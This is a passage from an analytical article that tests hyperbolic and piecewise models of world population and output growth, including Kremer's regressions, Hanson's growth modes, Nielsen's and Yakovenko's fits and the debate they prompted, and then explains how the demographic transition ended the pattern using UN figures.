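| 1990 | 37 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 1970 | 35 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 1950 | 33 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 1800 | 26 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1500 | 21 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The four decades after 1950 supply 65% of the variation in population that determines the slope. Removing all four hardly changes the coefficient, so post-war growth alone did not produce the fitted line. The relationship depends more on the data since 1500. In the data before 1500, the coefficient is about as large as its standard error of 0.11, and population explains almost none of the variation in growth.

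Kremer knew that short samples could fail to show a significant relation between growth and population. He blamed the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, which pulled growth far below the fitted line when population was at its highest so far. In his own unweighted tests, population became a significant predictor again after 1500, before industry could have affected the world total, apart from a lapse during the wars of the early seventeenth century. He preferred long averages: less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. The last increase depends on McEvedy and Jones's low population figure for the year 1.

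Garfinkel objected more broadly that the regressions show only that growth has sped up. A simple experiment supports this. It keeps Kremer's population figures but replaces his 37 growth rates with their averages over three spans: 0.10% before 1800, 0.84% from 1800 to 1950 and 1.88% afterwards. The growth rate then rises only in two jumps, but the regression still gives a coefficient of 0.50 and an R² of 0.90. It is therefore impossible to tell the jumps from a hyperbola using those two numbers alone.

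Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's study, thought this criticism exaggerated, because a curve of the wrong shape leaves errors that are correlated with one another, and Kremer had checked for that. The result of the check was not very reassuring. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which is about 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated, was 1.10, implying a correlation of roughly 0.45. Kremer suggested that a break around 200 BCE might be responsible, perhaps because earlier populations were still spreading into empty land. He also pointed out that not every rising variable gives a high R², since the calendar year explains almost nothing. But he conceded that a variable growing exponentially with time can, for some growth rates, leave population with no explanatory power in the regression.

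### Noise in the figures and uneven periods

The regression uses each population estimate twice, as the explanatory variable and in calculating the growth rate, so random errors bias the slope downwards, against Kremer's hypothesis. Overestimating a population by 20% lowers the calculated annual growth rate over the next 200 years by 0.09 percentage points, and the rate itself was often only about 0.05% before the year 1000. The flat result before 1500 is therefore weak evidence either for or against a hyperbola.

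The periods range from 700,000 years to 10 years. Averaging over a long period smooths out plagues and wars, so the growth rate should be less noisy, and Kremer confirmed that the squared errors shrink roughly in proportion to the length of the period. He therefore repeated the regression with each period weighted by its length. The coefficient barely changed, at 0.504, though R² fell to 0.62. With these weights, population was a significant predictor in every sample ending after 4000 BCE.

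The weights introduce a new problem, because three Stone Age periods, based on Deevey's guesses, hold 99% of the total weight. These periods make the fitted line start near zero growth at a very small population, so any later growth produces an upward slope. The weighted regression gives a coefficient of 0.35 when it stops at 1500. Starting it at 10,000 BCE lowers the coefficient to 0.19, with a standard error of 0.12. Leaving out the period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE as well lowers it to 0.03.

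Kremer also tried evenly spaced data, with ten periods of 200 years and a last one from 1800 to 1990. The coefficient doubled to 1.11. He expected some increase, since growth on a hyperbola speeds up within a long period, so the average growth rate over the period exceeds the rate at its start. Most of the increase comes from the last period, and without it the coefficient is 0.50.

A subtler fault is that Kremer's regression gives every period a separate error, whether the period lasts ten years or a thousand. In reality, a famine in one decade leaves fewer people to start the next, so it affects growth for centuries. Roodman regards this treatment of chance as internally inconsistent and likely to understate how often extreme outcomes occur, although he also credits Kremer with being the only earlier researcher to fit such a model to data with proper econometrics.

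Garfinkel fitted a regression with B free to population estimates up to 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5 for B. This range excludes the pure hyperbola but includes exponential growth. Roodman replied that the important question was whether B is above 0, and Garfinkel agreed. The range doesn't settle that question, because it contains both 0 and values well above it.

### Regions cut off by the sea

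In a single world series, population, technology, trade and cities all rise together, and no regression can show which drives the others. Comparing places at the same date partly avoids this problem. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the land bridges between several inhabited regions. If each region began with similar technology and the same population density, the larger regions had more potential inventors, and their technology should have improved faster. If technology instead improved at a pace unrelated to population, land area should make no difference.

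Kremer compared the regions around 1500, when European voyages reconnected them. The last column gives the model's prediction after he set research productivity to fit the Old World figure.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population | People per km² | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
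| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 | not given |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and the inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated a 1 in 24 chance that four inhabited regions would fall into order of size by luck, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included. Britain and Japan also fell behind the nearby mainland after the sea cut them off, and immigrants later brought farming or metalworking to them.

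Those odds assume that, if population had no effect, every order would be equally likely. But a larger landmass also tends to have more climates and more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could put the Old World first even if the number of inventors made no difference. More than half of Australia is desert with under 30 centimetres of rain a year. The regions also lost contact at different dates, and contact across the Sahara was so limited that the Old World may have been two regions. With only five cases, no statistical method can separate these influences from the effect of population. The density figures also do not clearly rank Tasmania below Australia.

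The numerical predictions are weaker than the ranking. The model gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density, and the research productivity it needs is more than six times what the world regression implies. Kremer attributed part of the gap to his starting population. With 10 million people in 10,000 BCE and Africa south of the Sahara treated separately, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2 per square kilometre. The original calibration also implies that the Old World's population was growing at 1.4% a year in 1500, when the actual world rate was about 0.25%, and that it would have become infinite around 1573. Lowering research productivity by 1% cuts the predicted density in 1500 from 4.85 to 1.9. This close to the singularity, a tiny adjustment can make the model match almost any density, so the match for the Old World is not evidence for the model.

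### Counting tools instead of people

Kremer inferred technology from population in the world series and from broad descriptions in the regional comparison. Anthropologists have since measured it directly. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* counted the types of tool that 40 small farming and herding groups used to get food, and the separate parts in those tools. Larger groups had more of both. Population size explained 27% of the variation in the number of tool types and 39% of the variation in the number of parts, and it remained the only significant predictor after controlling for the risk of food shortages.

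These data are far better than a guess about 5000 BCE, but they do not settle whether population size affects technology or the reverse. In Kremer's model, better technology supports more people, so a group with better tools would be larger even if its size had no effect on invention, and a comparison at one date would show the same correlation. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* studied islands, where contact between groups is easier to measure, and found simpler fishing and shellfishing tools where populations were small.

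Other findings conflict. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* notes that the link may hold better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers, yet people lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of the million years in Kremer's series. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distance improved over successive rounds only among those who saw one earlier plane, possibly because more examples overloaded people's memory. The experiment varied how many people each learner could copy, not how many inventors a society has. The same paper cites a review that disputes the usual account of Tasmania, arguing that its people lost simple bone tools but still made more complex things, including canoes and clothes.

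### When inventions get harder to make

The simple model assumes that existing technology makes new inventions easier in exact proportion. Kremer relaxed this by using an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g·N^ψ·A^φ

The exponent ψ measures how strongly population raises research output, and φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further invention. Substituting the population equation gives a scale exponent of

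B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

The regressions estimate only B, so many pairs of ψ and φ fit equally well. If ψ is 0, φ is 4 and α is two-thirds, B is 1 and technology accelerates without any effect from population. Kremer rejected this case because doubling A would then raise its growth rate eightfold. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but there was no similar rise in the twentieth. If φ cannot exceed 1, then a B of about 1 requires ψ to be at least about 1, which means that population does affect technological growth.

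The model has difficulty if φ is far below 1. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reported that estimating a key parameter from more recent data may remove the hyperbolic prediction, depending on the method. A low enough φ has this effect. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in American data for 1930 to 2015 that research has become steadily less productive. Roodman translates their result into a φ of about −2.1. With ψ at 1 and α at two-thirds, B is positive only if φ is above −2.

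| Assumption | φ | Share of land, 1−α | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Each invention adds a fixed amount to A | 0 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Recent American estimate | −2.1 | 1/3 | −0.03 |
| Same, with capital included | −2.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

The third row predicts growth that is practically exponential. The fourth shows how easily that conclusion changes. If output also depends on capital, which people can accumulate as the economy grows, land accounts for a smaller share of production and diminishing returns are weaker. Roodman's model, which adds capital and education, still predicts explosive growth for any φ above −9, and his re-estimate from the American data, −3.0, is well above that limit.

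It is also doubtful that an estimate from twentieth-century laboratories applies to farmers in 3000 BCE. Kremer himself combined modern growth rates with the historical regression to get a φ of 0.4 and a ψ of 1.2, under the constraint that B equal 1. If φ were low, the observed acceleration would still need an explanation, but it would have to be something other than the number of inventors.

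## One curve or several periods

Something other than the number of inventors may have changed the pace of population growth at particular dates. Those dates would be structural breaks, after which the population follows a different equation or the same equation with different constants. If population history contains such breaks, a single hyperbola averages over periods that followed different rules. Economists have tests for break dates, but the researchers who divide population history into periods have mostly relied on how well their separate curves fit.

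### Testing for a break

In 1960, the year of the doomsday paper, the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a known date. The analyst fits one model to the whole series, then fits the same model separately to the points before and after the date. Two sets of constants always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

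F = [(SSE − SSE₁ − SSE₂)/k] / [(SSE₁ + SSE₂)/(n − 2k)]

Here SSE is the sum of squared errors of the single model, SSE₁ and SSE₂ are the sums for the two separate models, k is the number of constants in each model and n is the number of data points. F is usually near 1 if there was no break, and a large value is evidence of one.

Chow's test works only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the series. Someone who tests 1750 because the graph turns upwards there has already searched for the most favourable date. In 1993 Donald Andrews dealt with this by calculating the statistic for every date except those near the ends, taking the largest value and comparing it with a higher threshold. When one constant may change, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to nearly 9. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. They compare all the ways of cutting the series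 into segments, pick the one with the smallest squared error, and test whether each extra break improves the fit enough to keep it. Their method also gives a margin of error for each break date.

Whether a test finds a structural break depends on the model being tested. In a perfect hyperbola the growth rate rises continuously, so a test for a constant rate will find a break, and with enough data, several. Those breaks rule out a single exponential but don't show whether the growth rate rose in steps or smoothly. A test of the hyperbola would have to check whether 1/N fell along the same straight line before and after the proposed break.

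Population series are also too short and noisy for these tests to detect moderate changes. In Kremer's table, the growth rates of the ten periods between the years 1 and 1500 have a standard deviation of about 0.08 percentage points. If the underlying rate doubled from 0.04% to 0.08% at a known date, with ten such periods on each side, the expected difference would be only 1.1 times its standard error, and a test at the usual 5% level would detect the change about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take more than 60 periods on each side, and more still if the date were unknown.

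The usual form of Andrews's test also excludes breaks in the first and last 15% of the points. In Kremer's series of 37 periods, that rules out any break after about 1940, because so many of his periods are recent decades. The test therefore cannot detect the slowdown that began around 1970, the best-documented change in the record.

Interpolated figures cause the opposite error. If a compiler estimates the population in the years 1 and 1000 and fills in the centuries between at a steady growth rate, the rate changes only at those two dates. A test on the filled-in series will find a highly significant break in the year 1, but only because the compiler's method puts the points on either side exactly on separate curves.

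A chain of exponentials can also closely imitate a smooth hyperbola. On modern estimates, world population grew 14-fold between the year 1 and 1960. Three exponentials joined end to end can stay within 5% of a hyperbola with the same growth over that period, a smaller error than the uncertainty in the estimates before 1800. The closest such chain grows at 0.07% a year until about 1235, at 0.17% until about 1750 and at 0.41% after that. The hyperbola has no break at either date, though a historian might recognise them as a medieval upswing and the start of the Industrial Revolution.

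The confusion works in the other direction too, because regressions like Kremer's can turn a step in the growth rate into apparent acceleration.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson modelled world output as coming from several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. A new, faster-growing economy is at first too small to affect the total, but it eventually becomes the largest, and total growth speeds up to match it. The table gives his constants for a plain sum of four exponentials and for a version with three modes and adjustable transitions.

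| Mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Largest from | Doubling time, three modes | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each named mode in the three-mode version grows more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it.

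The unnamed mode suggests a problem with the idea of distinct periods. Hanson could not match it to any historical economy and thought it served only to slow the transition from farming to industry. Without it, a plain sum of three exponentials fitted visibly much worse. Output did not switch from one constant growth rate to another in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, so the model needed an extra exponential to represent the transition.

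In his preferred version, Hanson replaced the sum with a formula from production theory. If x is the old economy and y the new one, total output is

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, because the two economies replace each other, and a value between 0 and 1 makes it more gradual, because each helps the other grow. Hanson found an *a* of 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry.

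The second value is so low that the industrial transition hardly resembles a break. The growth rate of Y is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. With Hanson's constants, the weight on industry rises from 10% to 90% over about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230. Growth accelerates smoothly throughout that period, which includes all the years with good data. The model implies that world output should have grown by about 5% in 2000 and 5.7% in 2025, but actual growth has been between 3% and 4% in most years since 2000.

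The hunting mode depends on very little evidence. Hanson replaced Deevey's Stone Age figures with estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Those two estimates and a figure of about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE are practically the only points behind two million years of exponential growth. The genetic research he cited could not reject exponential growth over that time, but it did not establish it either.

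Commenting on Garfinkel's study, Roodman objected that a sum of exponentials has no theory behind it. Taken literally, it means that the beginnings of every later revolution already existed in the Stone Age but took a long time to become measurable. Growth in such a model depends on the date, whereas in a hyperbolic model it depends on the state of the economy. Hanson did suggest that a faster mode might become possible only once the world reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Growth would then speed up in steps instead of smoothly, but scale would drive it in both cases.

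Hanson also estimated that if the next mode speeds up growth by as much as earlier ones did, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He used the amount output grew under hunting and farming to estimate when that mode would arrive, and got 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000. The four-term sum gave dates between 1963 and 2162. Three or four examples are too few to show how such transitions usually go.

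### Nielsen's hyperbolas

Nielsen divided the same twelve thousand years into periods of hyperbolic growth. At first he found two straight lines on the reciprocal plot, one before 500 BCE and one after 500 CE. He later found that some points after 1400 lay consistently above the second line, so he split it in two. The singularity dates in the table follow from his fitted constants.

| Period | C (billion person-years) | Singularity date | Growth rate, start to end |
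|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BCE | 45 | 103 BCE | 0.010% to 0.252% |
| 500–1200 | 290 | 2013 | 0.066% to 0.123% |
| 1400–1950 | 223 | 2037 | 0.157% to 1.142% |

Nielsen concluded that growth was hyperbolic for 89% of the past 12,000 years and "remarkably stable". The constants do not look stable, since the rise in C from 45 to 290 means that a population of any given size grew less than one-sixth as fast after 500 CE as before 500 BCE. If larger populations grow faster because they contain more inventors, inventors must have become far less productive during the classical era. Nielsen offered no mechanism for this. The rise in C coincides with a change in the compiler of his data, which is a simpler explanation.

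The earliest hyperbola is also a loose fit. It gives 9 million people in 5000 BCE, for which the Census Bureau lists estimates from 5 to 20 million. The oldest guesses largely determine the slope of its line on the reciprocal plot, as they do for other unweighted fits.

The gap between 1200 and 1400 has better support. Nielsen attributes it to five disasters, including the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, that together killed about 89 million people. He explains the slightly faster growth afterwards as recovery from these losses. Recovery can account for a century or two of faster growth, but his third line lasts 550 years.

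Nielsen describes growth after 1950 only as a transition to an "unknown trajectory". He says the Industrial Revolution had no effect on population growth. In *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained*, Nielsen (2016) criticised the economist Oded Galor, who asks why growth suddenly took off after long stagnation. Nielsen argues that there was no sudden takeoff, and that the apparent spurt is an illusion created by the shape of a hyperbola.

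That argument is circular, because a hyperbola never contains a spurt, whatever data it is fitted to. The question is whether the data would reveal a spurt. Maddison's series, which Nielsen used for this comparison, has no world total between 1700 and 1820, so it cannot show whether growth changed suddenly in the 1760s.

### Yakovenko's four regimes

Yakovenko used the same reciprocal plot and did find a sharp change near the Industrial Revolution. His equation combines exponential and hyperbolic growth:

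dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

He derives it from two assumptions. A quantity F, which stands for knowledge, infrastructure and living standards, sets the growth rate of population. F in turn grows at a rate proportional to the number of people:

(1/N)(dN/dt) = F/c and (1/F)(dF/dt) = N/C

where c and C are constants. Under these equations F/c and N/C rise by exactly the same amount each year, so the difference between them never changes. Calling that difference 1/T gives a growth rate of 1/T + N/C, which is the combined equation. The solution is

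N = N_B/(e^((t_c − t)/T) − 1)

Here N_B = C/T is the population at which the two terms are equal. Yakovenko fitted this formula separately to the data before 1700 and to the data from 1700 to 2000.

| Period | Kind of growth | Constants | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | nearly exponential | T = 2,800 years | 3130 |
| 3000 BCE–1693 | superexponential | the same T, C = 1,090 billion | 3130 |
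| 1693–2000 | hyperbolic | T = 593 years, C = 263 billion | 2030 |
| After 2000 | rising to a peak | peak of 8.23 billion | none |

The first two periods share one equation and one set of constants. Growth looked exponential at first, at about 0.036% a year, because the population was far below N_B (390 million), a level it passed in 1191. Yakovenko calculates that the world would now have about 200 million people if the earliest exponential had continued, and about 800 million if the superexponential curve had continued.

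The paper gives two values for the first growth time T. It is 2,800 years in the main text but 2,080 in the abstract of the version published in *Physica A*, as reprinted on Yakovenko's web page *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (last updated in February 2026). The other constants support 2,800. C divided by N_B is about 2,800 years, and the date at which the curve reaches N_B should be 3130 − T·ln 2, which gives 1189 if T is 2,800 and 1688 if T is 2,080. The 2,080 is almost certainly 2,800 with two digits transposed.

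The two fitted curves cross in 1693. Because C is about a quarter as large on the later curve, the growth rate jumps about fourfold at the crossing, from 0.09% to 0.39% a year on Yakovenko's constants. Growth calculated from Taagepera's averages rises more gradually, from 0.17% a year in the sixteenth century to 0.23% from 1600 to 1750 and 0.40% from 1750 to 1800. The sharp corner in 1693 comes from joining two smooth curves.

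Nielsen's third line has no bend at 1693. He and Yakovenko used different compilations and divided the data differently. Yakovenko fitted one curve to everything from the start of farming to 1700, and it grows too slowly at the end. Nielsen started a new line in 1400 and needed no change at industrialization. The date and size of the break therefore depend on which earlier periods are fitted with the same formula.

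Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost in proportion to population, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. But two quantities that rise steeply over the same three centuries will correlate whatever the cause. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel pointed out that coal hardly mattered to the world economy before the nineteenth century, so it cannot explain faster growth between 1500 and 1800. For most of the nineteenth century, clearing forests also added more carbon dioxide to the air than burning fuel did.

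### The predicted peak of 2030

Since 2000, the points for 1/N have bent upwards, away from Yakovenko's hyperbola. He replaced the straight line with a curve that approaches zero and turns back before reaching it:

1/N = √((t_c − t)² + τ²)/C

Far from t_c, τ makes almost no difference, and the formula gives the old hyperbola. At t_c, 1/N equals τ/C, so population peaks at C/τ instead of becoming infinite. With t_c at 2030 and τ at 32 years, the peak is 8.23 billion. The curve is symmetrical about the peak, so it falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, its value in 1998.

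The fit used World Bank figures up to 2023, which are slightly lower than the United Nations figures. Yakovenko warned that the fit might not apply to the UN series. In the table, the UN figures after 2023 are projections from the UN's 2024 revision.

| Year | Yakovenko's curve (billions) | World Bank | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.04 | 8.06 | 8.09 |
| 2024 | 8.09 | 8.14 | 8.16 |
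| 2025 | 8.13 | | 8.23 |
| 2026 | 8.17 | | 8.30 |

According to UN figures, world population had by mid-2025 reached the maximum that Yakovenko predicted for 2030, and it was still growing by about 70 million people a year. For population to peak in 2030, that annual increase would have to fall to zero within four years. Most forecasts put the peak decades later. The UN still expected a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author expect a much earlier and lower peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

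The curve stays close to total population for three centuries, but its growth rates were wrong well before 2023. Its growth rate peaks in 1998, at about 1.6% a year, thirty years after the actual peak.

Yakovenko argues that hyperbolic growth ended because growth cannot keep speeding up once the growth time, which is 1 divided by the growth rate, shrinks to about the length of a human life. His formula puts the minimum growth time at 2τ, or 64 years. The actual growth time was already down to 48 years in 1968, which weakens his explanation.

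Yakovenko adds that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history and would not alter his main findings. But he also reports that no value of τ can fit the population after 2000 if the singularity date is 2040 or 2050 instead of 2030. The formula puts the population peak at the singularity date, so a peak in 2045 would contradict it.

Yakovenko uses the same date to reject Kapitza's formula, in which population levels off and the number of people added each year peaks at t_c. Kapitza first expected that peak around 2007 and later estimated 2000, and Yakovenko objects that neither date agrees with a t_c of 2030. But the annual increase on Yakovenko's own curve also peaks around 2007, while the actual peak came around 1990.

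### A new formula for each departure

In 1960, one hyperbola with three constants covered two thousand years of population growth. Nielsen's version has six constants and leaves out about 1,200 years of transitions, while Yakovenko's has seven and an extra equation for the years since 2000. In each case, growth departed from the old curve and the author added a new one. The extra constants would matter less if evidence independent of the population figures set the break dates. The Black Death provides such evidence for one of Nielsen's gaps, but the break date of 1693 comes only from the crossing of two fitted curves.

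This practice protects the general idea of hyperbolic growth from evidence against it, because it treats the failure of a single hyperbola as a transition between two. The fits can still be useful summaries of the centuries they cover, and the line from about 1700 to 1950 is a good one. They are much less useful for forecasting, because the forecaster also has to know when the current formula will stop applying. Nielsen's and Yakovenko's curves have singularities in 103 BCE, 2013, 2030, 2037 and 3130. Population left each curve long before its singularity, by about 30 years in the closest case and more than 1,400 in the furthest.

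Some researchers still use a single curve. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted one hyperbola to world population from 1000 to 2020. They treat reproduction as an interaction between pairs. A population of N people has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so births rise with the square of N and growth is hyperbolic. But a woman does not have more children because the population is larger. The number of couples rises in proportion to N, which gives exponential growth.

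Their more useful point is that the singularity arises only when the equation treats time as continuous. If population changes in separate steps, such as years or generations, each step adds a finite number of people and the total never reaches infinity. This removes the mathematical need for a cutoff like Yakovenko's, but it doesn't explain why growth slowed, since the stepwise version keeps accelerating.

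### The Industrial Revolution as a step or a slope

Garfinkel compared a long hyperbolic trend with a single transition around the Industrial Revolution, in which some barrier fell or some feedback began and growth went from slow to fast within a few centuries. He concluded that the single transition fits the evidence at least as well. When he extended his regression of growth on population one date at a time, B was not significantly above 0 until about 1750. From 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential also had a smaller squared error than a pure hyperbola.

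These results are evidence against the pure hyperbola, but weaker evidence for constant growth, because acceleration is often hard to detect in a short, noisy series. When Garfinkel weighted each period by its length, B was significantly above 0 for most of the series, but this was almost entirely due to the single period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

Christiano answered that a series of three exponentials is a terrible fit to the data after 1500. The next table tests this on Taagepera's averages. The second column gives each period's growth rate, which would be constant if growth were exponential. The third divides that rate by the period's average population, and would be constant if growth were hyperbolic.

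| Period | Growth rate per year | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 400–1000 | 0.06% | 0.25% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| 1500–1600 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 1600–1750 | 0.23% | 0.36% |
| 1750–1800 | 0.40% | 0.47% |
| 1800–1900 | 0.56% | 0.45% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.87% | 0.43% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.84% | 0.66% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.31% | 0.23% |

Christiano is right about this period. The growth rate rose in every interval from 400 to 1960, whereas after a single step it would have settled at a new level. Between 1500 and 1950 the growth rate rose fivefold, while the growth rate per billion people rose by only about a quarter. The hyperbola doesn't fit exactly either, since the growth rate per billion people was nearly twice as high in the late eighteenth century as in the early Middle Ages.

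Garfinkel replied that he would not expect a real transition to look like two exponentials, especially for the whole world, because new methods spread unevenly. That is reasonable, but it makes his hypothesis harder to test, because a transition that lasts four centuries and can take any shape will fit almost any acceleration. Besides doubting the figures for 1500 to 1800, he noted that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas was a one-off event that distorted those centuries by letting farmers cultivate land too poor for wheat or rice.

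The crops matter for interpreting the supposed break around 1750. Britain had about 1% of the world's people in 1800, so raising its growth rate by one percentage point would have raised the world rate by only about 0.01 points. The world rate rose by 0.17 points from 1600–1750 to 1750–1800. Most of that increase must have come from elsewhere, especially China, whose population more than doubled in the eighteenth century according to the figures Christiano used. A break in world population around 1750 would therefore not be evidence that industry caused a jump.

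The penalty for extra constants also counts against three exponentials, as Christiano argued. He added that nobody would take them seriously without a folk belief in two great revolutions, and that Garfinkel could not rely on that belief while dismissing the population figures as folklore. This objection is only partly fair, because historians know about steam engines, wages and coal from records independent of world population estimates. But while those records are good evidence that British industry changed, they are weak evidence about the world's growth rate.

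Garfinkel gave several reasons to expect a change of regime. Before industry, almost everyone farmed, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, and organised research hardly existed. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, because separate causes rarely move together. Garfinkel thought these causes had moved together because one led to another. He cited the historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, and that higher wages made labour-saving machines profitable where coal was cheap.

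Any account based on population alone has trouble explaining why industrialization began in Britain rather than China, which had roughly thirty times as many people. Christiano's answer was that the model describes the world over many centuries, so a lead of a few hundred years for one region is noise. That noise can be large in Roodman's hyperbolic model of world output, which includes random shocks. When simulations restart the model in 10,000 BCE, growth takes off before the year 1 in about a quarter of them. Allowing takeoff dates thousands of years apart protects the model from the objection about Britain, but it also means the model explains little about why growth took off when it did.

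A sudden change in one place can also produce a smooth curve for the world. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the discussion that each invention brings large gains at first and smaller ones as it spreads. If inventions come close together, their combined gains look like steady exponential growth. Even a dramatic improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have shown in total output, because most of the economy was farming. Christiano described the same effect for a fast-growing group, which noticeably speeds up world growth only once it makes up a large part of the world.

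Opinions remained divided after the exchange. Garfinkel found the two accounts at least similarly plausible and leaned towards a transition. Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano but was open to the possibility of sudden episodes of acceleration. His own model, fitted to output up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance of output at least as high as the actual 1820 level. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth.

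Neither account predicts the halving of the population growth rate after 1968, shown in the last row of the table. A hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising with population, and a step to a faster regime would leave it at its new level. Christiano conceded that the recent slowdown in economic growth is less surprising if growth comes in steps.

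## How the demographic transition ended the pattern

Demographers explain the halving of the growth rate by looking separately at births and deaths, which the fitted curves combine into a single rate. Before the demographic transition, birth and death rates are both high and nearly cancel. According to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), world population grew by only about 0.04% a year before 1700, because very high child mortality offset high fertility. During the transition, death rates fall first while birth rates stay high, so the population grows quickly. Growth slows when birth rates fall too.

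### Births and deaths since 1950

The birth rate and death rate are the yearly numbers of births and deaths per 1,000 people. For the world as a whole, the birth rate minus the death rate, divided by ten, is the growth rate in per cent.

| Period | Births per 1,000 | Deaths per 1,000 | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 36.9 | 19.4 | 1.7% |
| 1955–59 | 35.4 | 16.6 | 1.9% |
| 2019 | 18.2 | 7.6 | 1.1% |
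| 2025 | 16.1 | 7.7 | 0.8% |

The death rates for the 1950s come from Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate*, which uses UN data. The figures for 2025 are also from Statistics Times. The 2019 row is from *World Population Prospects 2019* (2019), by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The encyclopaedia article *Birth rate* gives the birth rates for the late 1950s and for 2000–05 (21.0). These sources use different UN revisions, so small differences between rows mean little.

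In the 1950s the death rate was falling much faster than the birth rate. The death rate dropped from 19.4 per 1,000 people in 1950 to 16.0 in 1958, then jumped to 18.1 in 1960, when about 8 million more people died than in 1958. The famine in China during the Great Leap Forward caused most of the extra deaths. The doomsday paper therefore appeared in a year of unusually slow growth, and the recovery from the famine helped push the growth rate to its peak a few years later.

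The birth rate depends on the age mix of a population as well as on how many children women have. Demographers remove the effect of age mix by using the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current rates. Visic calculates from UN data in *Population When You Were Born* that the global rate peaked at 5.31 in 1963 and had fallen to 2.23 by 2026. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, or slightly more where many girls die young. About 72% of people now live in countries below 2.1. Even in Africa, where fertility is highest, the rate has dropped from almost 7 in the 1970s to almost 4, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024).

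### From peak fertility to peak population

The total number of people responds last to a fall in fertility. The table lists the peaks in order, using UN estimates and projections.

| Quantity | Year of peak | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman | 1963 | 5.31 |
| Growth rate | 1964 | 2.25% |
| People added per year | about 1990 | 93 million |
| Births per year | 2012 | 146 million |
| Population | 2084 (projected) | 10.3 billion |

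The date of peak growth varies a little with the data series. Golosovsky gives 2.1% in 1962, and Roodman gives 2.1% in 1968.

The number of people added each year is the growth rate multiplied by the population, so it rises as long as the population grows faster than the growth rate falls. Between 1964 and 1990, the growth rate fell by about 1% of its value each year, while the population grew by around 2%. After 1990, the growth rate fell by about 2% of its value each year while the population grew by only about 1.2%, and the annual increase began to shrink. It is now about 69 million, slightly less than in the mid-1960s, when the world had fewer than half as many people.

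Births peaked later still because the large generations born before 1990 had reached childbearing age, an effect demographers call momentum. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) attributes 79% of the growth expected by 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to today's youthful age structure. A population of 8.3 billion can grow or shrink depending on how many young women it includes, but the hyperbolic equation gives the same growth rate in either case because it depends only on population size, N.

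The 2024 revision is still the UN's newest, and the UN Population Division still presented it as its flagship report in the autumn of 2026. An interim update in March 2026 changed only the figures for Togo. Our World in Data's *Population & Demography* lists its next expected update for July 2027.

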